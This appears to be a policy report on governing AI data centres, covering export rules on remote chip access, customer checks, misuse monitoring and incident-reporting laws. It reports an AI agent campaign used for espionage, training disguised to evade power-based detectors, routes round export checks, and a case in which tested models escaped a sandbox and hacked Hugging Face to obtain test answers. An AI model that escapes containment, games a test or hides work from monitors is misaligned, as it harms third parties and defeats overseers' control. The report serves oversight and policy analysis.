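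The export rule applies to a Chinese company much earlier than the safety laws do. With 760 chips, the company would need more than a year to reach 10^25 operations and more than ten years to reach 10^26. The export rule is based on how much capacity a customer can use, so the operator knows on the first day whether a licence is necessary. A safety law that counts the operations in a training run applies only once the run is large or the developer expects it to become large.

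A customer headquartered in Canada, for example, could rent the whole facility and exceed both safety thresholds within 90 days without needing a licence under this end-use rule. The EU AI Act would still apply if the customer offered the model in Europe, and the chips might have needed a licence if the host state were Malaysia or one of the other four countries that the rule singles out. But if the customer kept the model for private use in the host state, it could build one of the world's larger AI models without telling any government.

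The first row of the table matters most for misuse. Thirteen chips, less than 2% of the export threshold, can run a large open-weight model. A criminal group that used such a model to break into hospital networks would fall below the threshold whatever country it came from.

### The reseller's customer

Suppose the research group in the example rents 300 chips through a reseller, and the operator carries out all three checks.

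When an operator's customer is a reseller, an identity check produces only the reseller's name and a clean company record. To find out who the reseller's customers are, the operator has to require the reseller by contract to identify them and pass on their names. The reseller may object, because the operator could use the names to take its customers. The operator could let an independent firm hold the names, or ask only for the names of customers who rent more than a set number of chips. Both companies have a reason to agree, because indirect access counts towards the threshold in the rule on remote access, and ignorance may not be a defence.

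The operator now has a name and checks who owns the group. Suppose the group is a non-profit association, registered in the host state and funded by grants, with no shareholders or parent company. Its funders may have the most influence over the work, but the operator will identify them only if it also asks where the money comes from. If the group instead had a Chinese parent, its 300 chips would come to only 40% of the threshold. The operator would have to add them to whatever it supplied to other such companies, but they would not require a licence on their own.

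Finally the operator asks what the group will do with the chips. The group replies that it is training a model on genetic sequences to design new proteins. This is the first answer that bears on how dangerous the work could be, though it may also be valuable medical research. A 2023 US order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousandth of the threshold for other models. The group's 300 chips would reach it in about ten days. An operator that knew the purpose could ask who supervises the research, whether anyone has reviewed its risks and who will receive the finished model.

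A malicious group would lie about its purpose, claiming, for example, to forecast the weather. A false declaration still gives the operator grounds to end the contract and may give prosecutors a case. The operator can also compare the declaration with the group's later use of the chips.

The first two checks would have satisfied the export rule without helping the operator recognize the danger. They were still worth doing, because the operator needs to know who the customer is to ask about the purpose and to find them if something goes wrong.

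### Shell companies and intermediaries

Identity and ownership checks also have to work against customers who try to defeat them. The best-known current case is Megaspeed, an intermediary that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes it as a Singapore company that US officials suspect of passing chips on. Johnson describes it as a Chinese company and relays reports of $12 billion in chip deals with Nvidia, with some of the chips possibly going to China. Neither article reports a finding against the company. The two outlets give different nationalities for a firm that US officials have been examining closely, so an operator with a registration certificate and a sales deadline is unlikely to identify such a customer more reliably.

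Trade statistics suggest that diversion is widespread. According to Nanos and colleagues, the servers China reports importing from Taiwan are worth 75 times as much as those Taiwan reports shipping there. China records where a product was made, while Taiwan records where it was sent, so a Taiwanese server that goes to Malaysia and then to China appears only in the Chinese figures. Servers in the Indonesian and Malaysian data average $350,000 to $450,000, which Nanos and colleagues argue only AI servers could explain. They estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have reached China, enough power for about a million H100s if that figure includes cooling.

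The evidence for some diversion is strong, but the total is less certain. The trade category also includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China, some mismatch between countries' figures is normal, and SemiAnalysis bases its total partly on private sources. The figures also concern chips moved across a border, so they show that checks on buyers have failed but provide little evidence about checks on renters. Until November 2026, most Chinese companies had no need to rent under a false name because renting was legal. The new rule gives them a reason to start, so past experience probably understates how much evasion operators will face.

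Three ways around the rule are easy to foresee. A company could rent through a front with a local director and no visible link to its real client. The words "to or for" make this illegal but don't make it easy to detect. The company could also move its headquarters and parent company to a country that is not on the list, which may be lawful if the move is genuine. Or it could split its demand among operators. For example, it could rent 3,500 chips by taking 700 from each of five unconnected data centres, each of which would stay below the threshold. A single training run across all five would probably need a connection that made them linked data centres, so splitting is better suited to running finished models and small experiments. No single operator would see the total, which is one reason for a host state to collect the figures itself.

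Blacklists have a similar weakness, because a listed company can trade through a subsidiary with another name. In 2025, BIS issued a rule that extended restrictions on certain listed companies to businesses in which they owned at least half, then suspended it that November. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) set the suspension to end on November 9, 2026, unless BIS extended it. Whether or not the rule is in force, an operator that compares only names with a blacklist can miss these subsidiaries, so it also needs to check who owns the customer.

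### Headquarters or conduct

Most of the dangers BIS cites to justify the remote-access rule are uses of AI: developing weapons of mass destruction, spying on and disrupting computer networks, stealing algorithms and spreading disinformation. A safety regulator would worry about most of these too. But the rule tests where a company is headquartered, so its value for safety depends on how well that location predicts the company's conduct.

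The test has serious arguments in its favour. An operator can apply it before anyone has done anything wrong, and without judging whether a research plan is dangerous. It also reflects a real difference in companies' power to refuse their governments. Chinese law obliges organisations to assist the state's intelligence work, so a well-meaning company in Shenzhen may be unable to refuse a request that a company in Toronto could challenge in court. If the fear is that a rival state's armed forces will use the model, the parent company's location is highly relevant, and a customer's sincere promise about its plans offers little assurance.

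An ownership check is a much weaker test for other dangers. A terrorist group, a criminal gang or a careless start-up can come from any country. A model trained by a Canadian company may malfunction as badly as one trained by a Chinese company, and a company's address does not show whether it tested the model. The check would miss most of the serious harms that safety rules address.

The rule might improve safety indirectly, by slowing Chinese developers who publish the weights of capable models and so giving defenders more time to prepare. It is unclear how long the delay would be. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) relays a forecast that Chinese developers will train at home and run their finished models abroad. Neither the host state nor the United States could then set conditions on the training. A host state that rents chips to these developers could ask for test results in return, but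 it would lose that opportunity if they moved their training home.

US politicians also value the rule for reasons unrelated to safety. In *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the chairman of the Select Committee on the CCP welcomed it both for keeping chips out of "ill-intentioned hands" and for protecting America's lead in AI. Protecting that lead is a reason to turn away even a harmless Chinese company, because its success could narrow the lead, but a host state that cares only about safety would have no reason to refuse it.

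#### The objection from discrimination

Critics can object that a headquarters test treats companies as suspects because of where they are based. A Chinese hospital group needs a licence to train an X-ray model above the threshold, while a Canadian company with a much riskier project does not.

Defenders can reply that the rule applies to companies, not individuals. It does not cover a Chinese citizen who founds a company in the host state with no parent company elsewhere. The rule also does not ban the hospital group, which may apply for a licence or rent fewer than 760 chips. These are good defences of the rule as written, but they do not describe how the market has responded.

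Within a week, companies that sell Nvidia chips had told cloud firms they would supply nothing if any of the capacity went to Chinese companies, according to a CNBC report based on two unnamed people and relayed in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). Nvidia's own limit had been half of a customer's chips, and the US rule allows access up to the threshold without a licence. The sellers' reaction is understandable, because they could lose their export rights over a mistake but would lose only one sale by refusing a lawful Chinese customer.

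An operator under the same pressure may go further and turn away local founders with Chinese names or investors, because that is quicker than studying their share registers. A host state's discrimination law may forbid this, and the operator would then face legal risk whether it accepted or refused these customers. The host state could reduce that risk by publishing what evidence of ownership is sufficient and by giving refused customers the right to an explanation and a review.

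Companies have delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of AI cloud business since the rule, according to a SemiAnalysis count reported by AIAIAI.FYI. Nanos and colleagues add that banks have put loans for related projects on hold. Thousands of Nvidia's B300 chips have gone up for sale, and rental prices for them have fallen by about 7% in a month, according to Stan. Lower prices hurt operators but help customers who rent chips, including the local start-up in the example. They also make computing power slightly cheaper for a dangerous customer from a country not on the list.

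### What a check on intended use would add

A use-based check would apply to all customers above a certain size, whatever their nationality. The operator would ask what kind of model the customer planned to train or run, how much computing power it expected to need, whether the training data included sensitive biological or cyber material, and who would have access to the result. Most answers would need no follow-up. A customer with a riskier plan would have to supply more evidence, such as a safety assessment or the name of its regulator.

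BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule*, now rescinded, instructed operators to ask, in some cases, whether a customer intended to export the model it trained. That question was about where the model would go, but operators could check for dangerous uses in the same way.

Reviewing large customers would cost a modest amount. Suppose a facility has 20 customers who each rent more than 100 chips, and each yearly review takes two working days. The operator would spend 40 working days a year on reviews. This would cost very little compared with the 35,000 chips in the example, which cost about $1 billion at roughly $30,000 each. It would be harder to find reviewers who know enough biology or computer security to recognise a worrying plan. A middle-sized host state could train a small team to serve all its operators.

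Small customers are harder to screen. If 13 chips are enough to misuse an open-weight model, a check that begins at 100 will miss many of the people it is meant to find. Lowering the limit to 10 would bring in a great many ordinary businesses, most of which would complete the form as a formality and come to resent it, and criminals would give the same answers. Intended-use checks at sign-up are therefore most useful for large training runs, which involve few customers and where a false plan is hard to sustain for months. For small customers running finished models, the operator would have to rely more on what it can observe later.

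#### The objection from privacy

Each deeper level of checking gives the operator more information that could harm an honest customer. A company's training plan may be its most valuable secret, and large cloud companies often develop AI models that compete with their customers'. A human-rights group that uses AI to analyse leaked documents may have good reason to hide its work from the host government. Governments may also demand the records. The January 2026 rule already requires exporters to give BIS the names of remote users in certain countries, and the November rule makes some exporters report on chips for US-headquartered companies in five others. A customer in the host state might not expect the US government to hold records of its business.

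Defenders of the checks can answer part of this objection by proposing limits on the information collected and who sees it. The operator could ask small customers only for their identity, and ask about use only when a customer rents enough chips to train a large model. An independent body could read those customers' plans and tell the operator only whether to proceed. The law could set a date for deleting the records and require a court order before police or intelligence services see them. Under these rules, an operator would know less about most of its customers than a bank knows about its own.

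These limits will not satisfy customers who distrust the host state itself, since a government that writes the privacy rules can ignore or change them. Their safest course is to rent elsewhere, and some whose work is harmless will do so. A host state can keep more of them by leaving the records with the independent body and letting customers see who has consulted their files. It would also have to agree with the home state on which records US officials may read, because an operator that depends on US chips can hardly refuse both governments.

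## Misuse monitoring: what an operator can see and what only a developer can see

Once a customer starts work, an observer can compare its activity with what it declared at sign-up. How much this reveals depends on which of three layers of information the observer has.

Misuse monitoring can draw on three layers of data. The first is billing and hardware data: which chips a customer rented and for how long, how much power the chips drew, and how much traffic passed between them. The second is account behaviour, such as how customers pay, where they log in from and how many requests they send. The third is the content of the prompts that users send to a model and of the model's outputs.

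| Layer | Who holds it | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing and hardware data | The operator | A large training run and its rough size | What the model is for, who uses it and what they ask |
| Account behaviour | The operator, for customers who rent chips; the developer, for people who use its model | A reseller, a group of linked accounts, a stolen password | Whether the requests were harmful |
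| Content | Whoever runs the model | A cyberattack in progress, a request for help with a pathogen | The user's real intentions, or anything done on another service |

Heim and colleagues found that customers can hardly falsify the billing records. Some operators also record how busy each chip is, but operators normally cannot read content. The operator of the example facility knows that its largest customer is running a model on 30,000 chips, but not what the model's users are asking it.

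### Telling training from inference

A host state may want to know whether a customer is training a new model or running a finished one, which is called inference, because many safety rules apply only to training. During training, the chips alternate between heavy computation and exchanging results, so their power draw rises and falls about once a second. Inference for many users at once doesn't produce such a regular pattern.

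Researchers tested this difference in 2026 by taking measurements at three distances from the chip. Rahman and Tajdari used nine readings that Nvidia chips report every second, including power, temperature and memory use (*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, 2026). Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cables of a single H200 chip while it ran 17 open-weight models and 25 non-AI tasks (*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, 2026). Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated what a meter on a whole data centre's power supply would record (*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, 2026). All three teams also tested their methods on training that the user had disguised.

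| Study | Data | Main result | Hardest disguise tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs on nine chip models | 98.2% accuracy; 3.06% of other work wrongly flagged as training | 43–87% detected |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 930 five-second recordings from one chip | 97% accuracy in separating training, inference and non-AI work | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an added rule |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power readings | At least 96% of undisguised training detected, with 1% false alarms | As little as 27% detected in five minutes, but at least 87% over a day |

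These rates are high, but most jobs in a data centre are harmless, so even a low error rate produces many false alarms. Suppose an operator checks 1,000 jobs, 50 of which are training runs. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier caught 98.9% of training, so it would find about 49 of the 50. It would also flag 29 of the other 950 jobs, so more than a third of its flags would be wrong. A flag is therefore a good reason to ask the customer about the job, but not strong enough evidence to cut the customer off.

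The best place to measure depends on who is watching whom. An operator can trust the readings from its own chips when it watches a customer, but a host state watching the operator cannot rely on them because, as Gargiulo and Kulp point out, the operator's software passes them on and could forge them. A state-owned probe would solve this, but the state would need physical access to the chips and probably a permanent presence on site. A meter on the building's power supply is far more practical for a host state that already controls the grid connection, and Kimpson and colleagues calculate that two readings a second are enough.

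The evidence for that meter is also the weakest, since it comes entirely from simulation, and other equipment with a similar rhythm would set off the alarm. The simulation gives one job 90% of the computing load and treats smaller training runs as background. At the example facility, such a meter might show that the frontier developer had switched its chips from serving users to training a new model, but it would not pick out the start-up.

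Even a perfect workload classifier would be little help in detecting misuse. A criminal who uses a finished model to hack a hospital runs ordinary inference, with the same power draw as a student asking for help with an essay. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds that the distinction between training and inference may become less useful, because developers increasingly improve results by using more computing power on each answer. Workload classification can support rules about building large models, but a host state needs another way to catch people who use models to do harm.

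### Estimating the size of a training run

An operator can estimate a run's size with the same calculation used for the 760 chips at the export threshold. Suppose a customer trains on 1,000 H100s for 30 days, which is 720,000 chip-hours. At the chips' full theoretical speed with 16-bit numbers, the run would use about 2.6 × 10^24 operations. Real training might reach 30% to 50% of that speed, so the actual total is probably between 0.8 × 10^24 and 1.3 × 10^24.

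The operator knows the chip-hours exactly but the efficiency only roughly. For most customers this uncertainty does not matter, because even the theoretical maximum compute is below the EU's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations. In this case the maximum is about a quarter of the threshold, so the operator can rule out a breach by this run without seeing the customer's code. A customer close to the threshold would have to supply more evidence.

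Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, apply the same arithmetic to a whole data centre. The operator would keep a register of what its chips had done, and an inspector would verify enough entries to show that too few unexplained chip-hours remained for a forbidden run. The inspector could verify an entry by rerunning part of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust. They call this "a tall order". A host state and a foreign developer would first have to agree on whose data centre to use.

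### What developers have caught

Most public evidence of misuse comes from developers, who see the content. OpenAI (2025) had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024, including networks running scams and covert influence operations. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They rated 33% of the accounts as medium risk or higher in the first half of that period and 56% in the second. Better detection may explain part of the rise. They also included only accounts whose activity they could describe in detail. Neither company's figures include misuse that it failed to detect.

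#### The hacking campaign of September 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes in unusual detail a hacking campaign that the company detected in mid-September 2025. The hackers, whom Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored, used its coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a handful. The AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

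Each task looked legitimate by itself, but the sustained activity triggered detection. Anthropic then spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign, banning accounts as it found them and warning the affected organisations.

The operator of the data centre where Claude was running would almost certainly not have noticed the campaign. At its peak, it sent several requests a second. If each of the 2,000 copies of the model at the example facility handled 50 requests at once, a campaign with 10 requests in progress would account for one ten-thousandth of the work. The operator's account records would have shown only one customer, the developer, behaving as usual.

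An operator is more likely to detect misuse when attackers rent machines from it directly, because probing other networks creates unusual traffic and leads victims to complain. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a criminal who used ten machines rented from Amazon's cloud to search for stolen credentials. Amazon could observe those machines, while Anthropic could observe the criminal's prompts.

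Transcripts can also mislead the developer. Anthropic acknowledges that in the 2025 campaign, Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that turned out not to work, so someone who read only the transcripts would have overestimated the damage.

#### Harm that no single exchange shows

Investigators can detect some misuse only by combining content with account behaviour. Anthropic found that an app studio in China had used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas on dating apps that it advertised as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, the personas talked with at least 25,000 users. The studio's instructions to the model looked like those for an ordinary role-playing service, and neither the deception nor the payments were visible in any exchange.

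Account records can also expose resellers. One account in the same disclosure was serving more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. In the largest case, which concerned distillation, Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to operators affiliated with Alibaba. At the peak, more than 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or about 850 each. The total is very large, but a busy company using a coding agent might also reach 850 exchanges a day per account.

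The content in the biological cases was clear, but they were difficult because the same experiment could lead to a vaccine or to a more dangerous virus. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists meant harm. It concludes that a developer needs to keep a record of use and know who the user is and which institution is behind the work. A host state could help, since it can find out whether a local laboratory exists and who supervises it more easily than a company in California can.

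Outside tips also help developers find misuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes an investigation that began with a lead from WhatsApp and found a Cambodia-based group using ChatGPT for investment and romance scams. In OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), the email address behind a ChatGPT account had reportedly also sent phishing messages. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that such activity is seldom limited to one platform and sometimes involves several AI models. A single developer can therefore rarely see a whole operation, but an authority that received leads from operators, developers and messaging services could combine them.

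### What confidential computing protects and what it hides

Confidential computing lets a customer use someone else's machine without trusting its owner. In a typical arrangement:

1. The customer encrypts its model and data, sends them to the data centre and keeps the key.
2. The chip sets aside a protected area of memory and loads the customer's software into it.
3. The chip proves by attestation that it is genuine and has loaded the right software, and the customer sends the decryption key to the protected area.
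4. The chip decrypts the model and runs it there. The operator's staff and other programs cannot read that memory.
5. The chip encrypts the results before they leave.

For the frontier developer in the example, this protects the weights from a dishonest technician and from the host state. It also protects a hospital that rents chips to analyse patients' records. The operator can still estimate the size of a training run by counting chip-hours and measuring power and traffic. But neither the operator nor the host state can see what the customer is doing, even if they have good reason to suspect a crime.

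Confidential computing changes less than it may seem to, because operators rarely look at content anyway. They refrain mostly because of policy and service design, which a court order might override. Confidential computing adds a technical barrier that the operator cannot remove on request.

How much oversight confidential computing removes depends on the customer. The developer of a closed model writes the software that runs inside the protected area, so it can still screen prompts and ban users. A customer running its own model may be the only party that can see the content, and if that customer is the wrongdoer, nobody else will know. This is good evidence for the conflict view, because a host state that requires confidential computing to protect weights may give up its last means of inspecting some of the customers it knows least about.

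The same technology can help a safety regulator. Heim and colleagues expect that customers could use it to prove facts about their work, such as which model they are running, without revealing anything else. Scher and Thiergart describe a protected area that runs only code approved by both the developer and an evaluator. The evaluator could test a model there without seeing its weights or showing the developer the test questions. They warn that existing chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state.

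### Monitoring without reading everything

The three main proposals for keeping some oversight while protecting secrets differ in what they would reveal and how close they are to being used.

Secure hardware would keep an **attested log**, a signed record of how much computing the chips had done and for which jobs. An inspector could use it to check a company's claims about its computing. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers a claim that 80% of a company's computing power serves users and only 20% trains models. According to Rahman and Tajdari, a trustworthy log of chip readings would need readings that the operator cannot alter, a signature on everything sent, and proof that nobody has replaced the monitoring software. Much of this hardware is still at an early stage of design. Even when it works, it will record the chips' operations but not any harm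 that results, so it would help enforce rules on training and do little against fraud or hacking.

**Monitoring inside the protected area.** A program would read the content where the model processes it and release only a warning. The nearest commercial equivalents came out of a dispute over data storage. Many businesses had contracts for zero data retention, under which the developer deletes each prompt and answer after processing it. The developer could still check each exchange but could not look for patterns across several. Anthropic therefore began keeping Fable 5 data for 30 days. It now also applies special data rules to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, including when customers reach Fable through Amazon's or Google's cloud. The company had predicted that its policy would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention", according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges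 Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative*.

OpenAI responded in August 2026 with a preview of Private Safety Processing. The system looks for patterns across exchanges on the customer's own infrastructure, or in storage encrypted with the customer's keys, and OpenAI learns only the type of suspicious activity it finds. Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse* reported that the company planned to start the rollout and publish a technical paper in September.

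Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a follow-up system that stores the logs in the customer's own cloud account. Automated monitoring searches recent traffic for signs of serious misuse and sends warnings to the customer. The rollout was due to begin in autumn 2026.

If a thief steals a bank's password, the bank will want a warning at once and can act faster than anyone else. But if the customer is itself planning an attack, a warning sent to the customer would only tell it about its own conduct. For safety, the developer should learn at least the type of activity, as in OpenAI's design, and a host state that requires such a system should specify that the developer receives this information.

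**Records opened only on cause.** Encrypted records would be kept for a fixed period and opened only if there was evidence of serious harm. The technical parts exist, since cloud companies already offer encrypted storage with keys that the customer controls. A host state would have to add a legal procedure that the home state accepts, and a safeguard against a guilty customer deleting the records first. An independent body could hold a locked copy and a second key, which it could use only with a court order. This would be the easiest of the three options to introduce soon, but it helps mainly after the harm, when investigators already know whose records they want.

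### The start-up with no developer behind it

All of this works best when a large developer monitors use. But the local start-up in the example uses an open-weight model whose original developer receives no prompts, keeps no logs and cannot ban anyone.

Suppose the start-up adapts the model on 64 H100 chips for three days. At 40% of their theoretical speed, the chips would perform about 7 × 10^21 operations, less than a thousandth of the EU's threshold. The operator could probably tell that the chips were training a model, since Rahman and Tajdari's data included 42 runs of a common method that trains a small set of added numbers and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. But the run would look much the same whether the start-up was teaching the model to read invoices or removing its tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

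The operator would not see the start-up's clients either, because their accounts are with the start-up and only the start-up can read their prompts. If a client used the model to plan an intrusion, the start-up would have to notice the pattern, link the accounts, ban them and warn the victims, as Anthropic did in 2025. A young company with a dozen employees probably doesn't have a team for this work, as Anthropic does.

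Such a company may also attract the users who most need monitoring. Anthropic describes a research platform that sent requests to a competitor's model after Claude refused them. As the large developers improve their monitoring, people with something to hide have more reason to look for a model that nobody monitors.

The host state can fill part of this gap because it has full legal authority over the start-up. It could require the company to screen prompts for serious misuse, keep records for a limited time, and name someone to handle complaints. It could also fund a shared screening program so that small companies don't each have to build their own. The operator would have to pass on complaints about traffic from the start-up's machines. These conditions would not follow from a security rule written to keep chips and weights away from adversaries, which supports the supplement view.

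None of these safeguards would stop a start-up that was itself the wrongdoer, or a criminal group that rented 13 chips and ran an open-weight model privately. The operator would see a small customer doing steady inference and paying its bills. Unless a victim or another company reported the misuse, the only remaining safeguard would be what the operator had learned about the customer at sign-up.

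### Privacy, trade secrets and the host state

People who object to monitoring have strong evidence of how much prompts reveal. Anthropic, a US company, discovered that two Chinese developers, Moonshot and DeepSeek, had been forwarding some of their customers' requests to Claude, probably without telling them. Those requests contained footage from hundreds of surveillance cameras in Chengdu and working credentials for a Russian government database. A host state that could read the prompts passing through a regional data centre might learn as much about its neighbours' governments, and about journalists and companies at home.

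Supporters of monitoring can reply that the host state could take hardware data from the operator and warnings from the developer, and see prompts only when a court approves a named investigation. This is a good answer in a country with independent courts. Elsewhere, foreign customers will reasonably prefer the technical barrier of confidential computing to a legal promise.

Monitoring can put trade secrets at risk even without access to content. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier research in which physical signals from chips revealed a model's internal design, and sometimes its weights. A frontier developer could therefore refuse to let a host state attach probes to its chips, and its home government would probably support the refusal. The best way to address this objection is to use the least revealing instrument that is adequate for the task. Gargiulo and Kulp's probe took 10 million readings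 a second, while the meter that Kimpson and colleagues simulated needs only two readings a second and covers the whole building. The meter would still show when a large training run began and ended, which might be useful to a competitor, so an inspector should report only whether the activity matched the declaration.

Banks, hospitals and law firms also object that they cannot freely share their clients' data. Customers told Anthropic that they had to notify clients and revise contracts for each new company that held their data, and that strict rules govern who may read material such as privileged legal documents. Storing the logs in the customer's own account resolves most of these objections, but a host state that demanded its own copy would raise them all again. The state can get much of the same benefit by requiring that the logs be kept for a fixed period and that a court can order the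 customer to produce them.

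## Incident reporting: which events reach which authority, and how fast

Monitoring helps people outside the company only if someone reports what it finds. A reporting rule sets which events must be reported, by whom, to which authority and how soon. The host state in the example has no such rule, and reports made under other countries' rules go to other authorities, so it may not learn of a serious event.

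Two kinds of law could apply. AI safety laws bind developers and mostly concern harm caused by models. Cyber-incident laws bind operators and cloud companies, and mostly concern break-ins and service interruptions. The EU's main cyber law is the NIS2 Directive, which member states had to write into national law by October 2024, though many were late. The UK's regulations date from 2018, and a bill to extend them to data centres was introduced in November 2025.

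Kodama and Chen give the deadlines for California and the EU Code of Practice. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* and KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) compare the state laws.

| Rule and status | Trigger | Who reports | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A "critical safety incident" | Frontier developer | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery |
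| New York RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | The same | Frontier developer | Department of Financial Services | 72 hours from establishing the incident, or from learning facts that support a reasonable belief in it |
| Illinois law, signed in July 2026 | The same | Frontier developer | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General | 72 hours |
| All three state laws | A critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Frontier developer | A law enforcement or public safety agency | 24 hours |
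| EU Code of Practice, enforceable since August 2026 | A serious incident involving the model | Developer that signed the Code | European AI Office | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm |
| EU NIS2 Directive, through national laws | Actual or possible severe disruption or financial loss, or considerable damage to others | Operator or cloud company | National cyber-incident team or regulator | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours, final report a month later |
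| UK regulations of 2018 | Substantial impact on a cloud service | Cloud company | Information Commissioner | 72 hours |
| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced | Actual or likely significant impact | Cloud companies and most data centres of 1 megawatt or more | Regulator and National Cyber Security Centre | First notice in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours |

The US federal government has no comparable system in operation. In 2022 Congress passed a law on cyber-incident reporting for critical infrastructure, but four years later the US had no settled definition of a reportable incident, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026).

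### Where the definitions part

The three state laws share one definition of a critical safety incident, which covers four kinds of event:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The laws define such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.
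3. The developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
4. A model uses deceptive techniques to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

Under the first item, a developer need not report that a spy has copied the weights if nobody comes to harm. A security agency may consider this the most serious event that can happen at an AI data centre. The developer must report the theft only if it later discovers that the theft led to an injury. By then the thief may have had the copy for months, and investigators would have to trace the injury back to it.

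The fourth item has the opposite effect, because it covers an event that a cyber-incident law probably would not. Suppose a model hides part of its work from the software that monitors it, but there is no intruder, nothing is stolen and the service runs normally. The developer must report the deception if it shows a large enough increase in risk, even if it has caused no harm. A host state that copied only a cyber law would miss this event. Copying only California's law would also leave a gap, since that law doesn't cover a theft that hurts no one, which the EU Code does.

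California's high reporting threshold fits poorly with the law's purpose. Legislators wanted authorities to learn promptly of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety", according to the text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025). An event that has already killed someone is no longer an emerging risk, and the government would probably hear of it anyway.

A narrow definition spares companies from reporting every minor fault and a small state office from reading about them, but California requires each report to give only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that such light reports could cover many more events, and that legislators should save narrow definitions for more burdensome disclosures.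 They would make the theft of a model or a loss of control reportable even if it caused no harm.

### The Hugging Face attack

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was a real-world test of these definitions. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, and had switched off the filters that normally block such work. The models were in a sandbox with no internet access. Arnold and Llerena describe how the models escaped through a previously unknown software flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) summarises California's legal complaint, which says that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days.

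Nobody was injured, so the first three items in the state definition did not apply. Arnold and Llerena examine each part of the fourth. The models may have deceived OpenAI, or they may simply have used every available means to finish the task. The test was designed to measure hacking skill, not to provoke an attack on a real company, so the exception for tests probably did not apply. The requirement of a materially greater catastrophic risk was the hardest to satisfy, because the actual damage was small. They conclude that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state took the same position, saying the attack did not meet the law's threshold.

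Arnold and Llerena also object to the logic of the fourth item. The law makes the duty to report depend on whether a model was deceptive and how much the risk has grown, but an authority needs the details in a report to judge either.

The EU rules may have missed the event too. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, points out that the AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and that its reporting duty applies to providers of models already on the market. One of the models was unreleased, but his argument is weaker for the other, GPT-5.6 Sol, if OpenAI had already put it on the European market. The exemption matters because developers run their most dangerous tests before release, often with safeguards switched off.

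The attack also shows that a short deadline achieves little if the company does not know what has happened. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement and disclosed it on July 16 without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI identified its own models five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* notes OpenAI's claim that it learned from Hugging Face, days after the attack, that it had lost control. Since California's 15-day deadline runs from discovery, the victim may know of an attack well before the developer's 15 days begin. A rule that also required victims and operators to report would depend less on the developer's monitoring.

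It was unclear even whether the home state's federal government had heard from OpenAI. When The National (2026) asked, the FBI declined to comment.

### Copied weights at the example facility

Suppose that in 2027, with all three state laws in force, the operator of the example facility discovers that someone has copied the frontier developer's weights. The thief is unknown and nobody has been harmed. The operator tells the developer immediately, so any reporting deadlines for the two run from the same hour. The host state is outside the EU and has no cyber-incident law. The last column shows what would change if the state had a law like NIS2.

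| Time since discovery | What the developer must report | What the operator must report in the example | What the operator would have to report under a law like NIS2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | Nothing | Nothing | An early warning to the host state's cyber-incident team |
| 72 hours | Nothing to New York or Illinois | Nothing | A fuller notice to the same team |
| Five days | The theft, to the European AI Office, if the developer signed the Code | Nothing | Nothing new |
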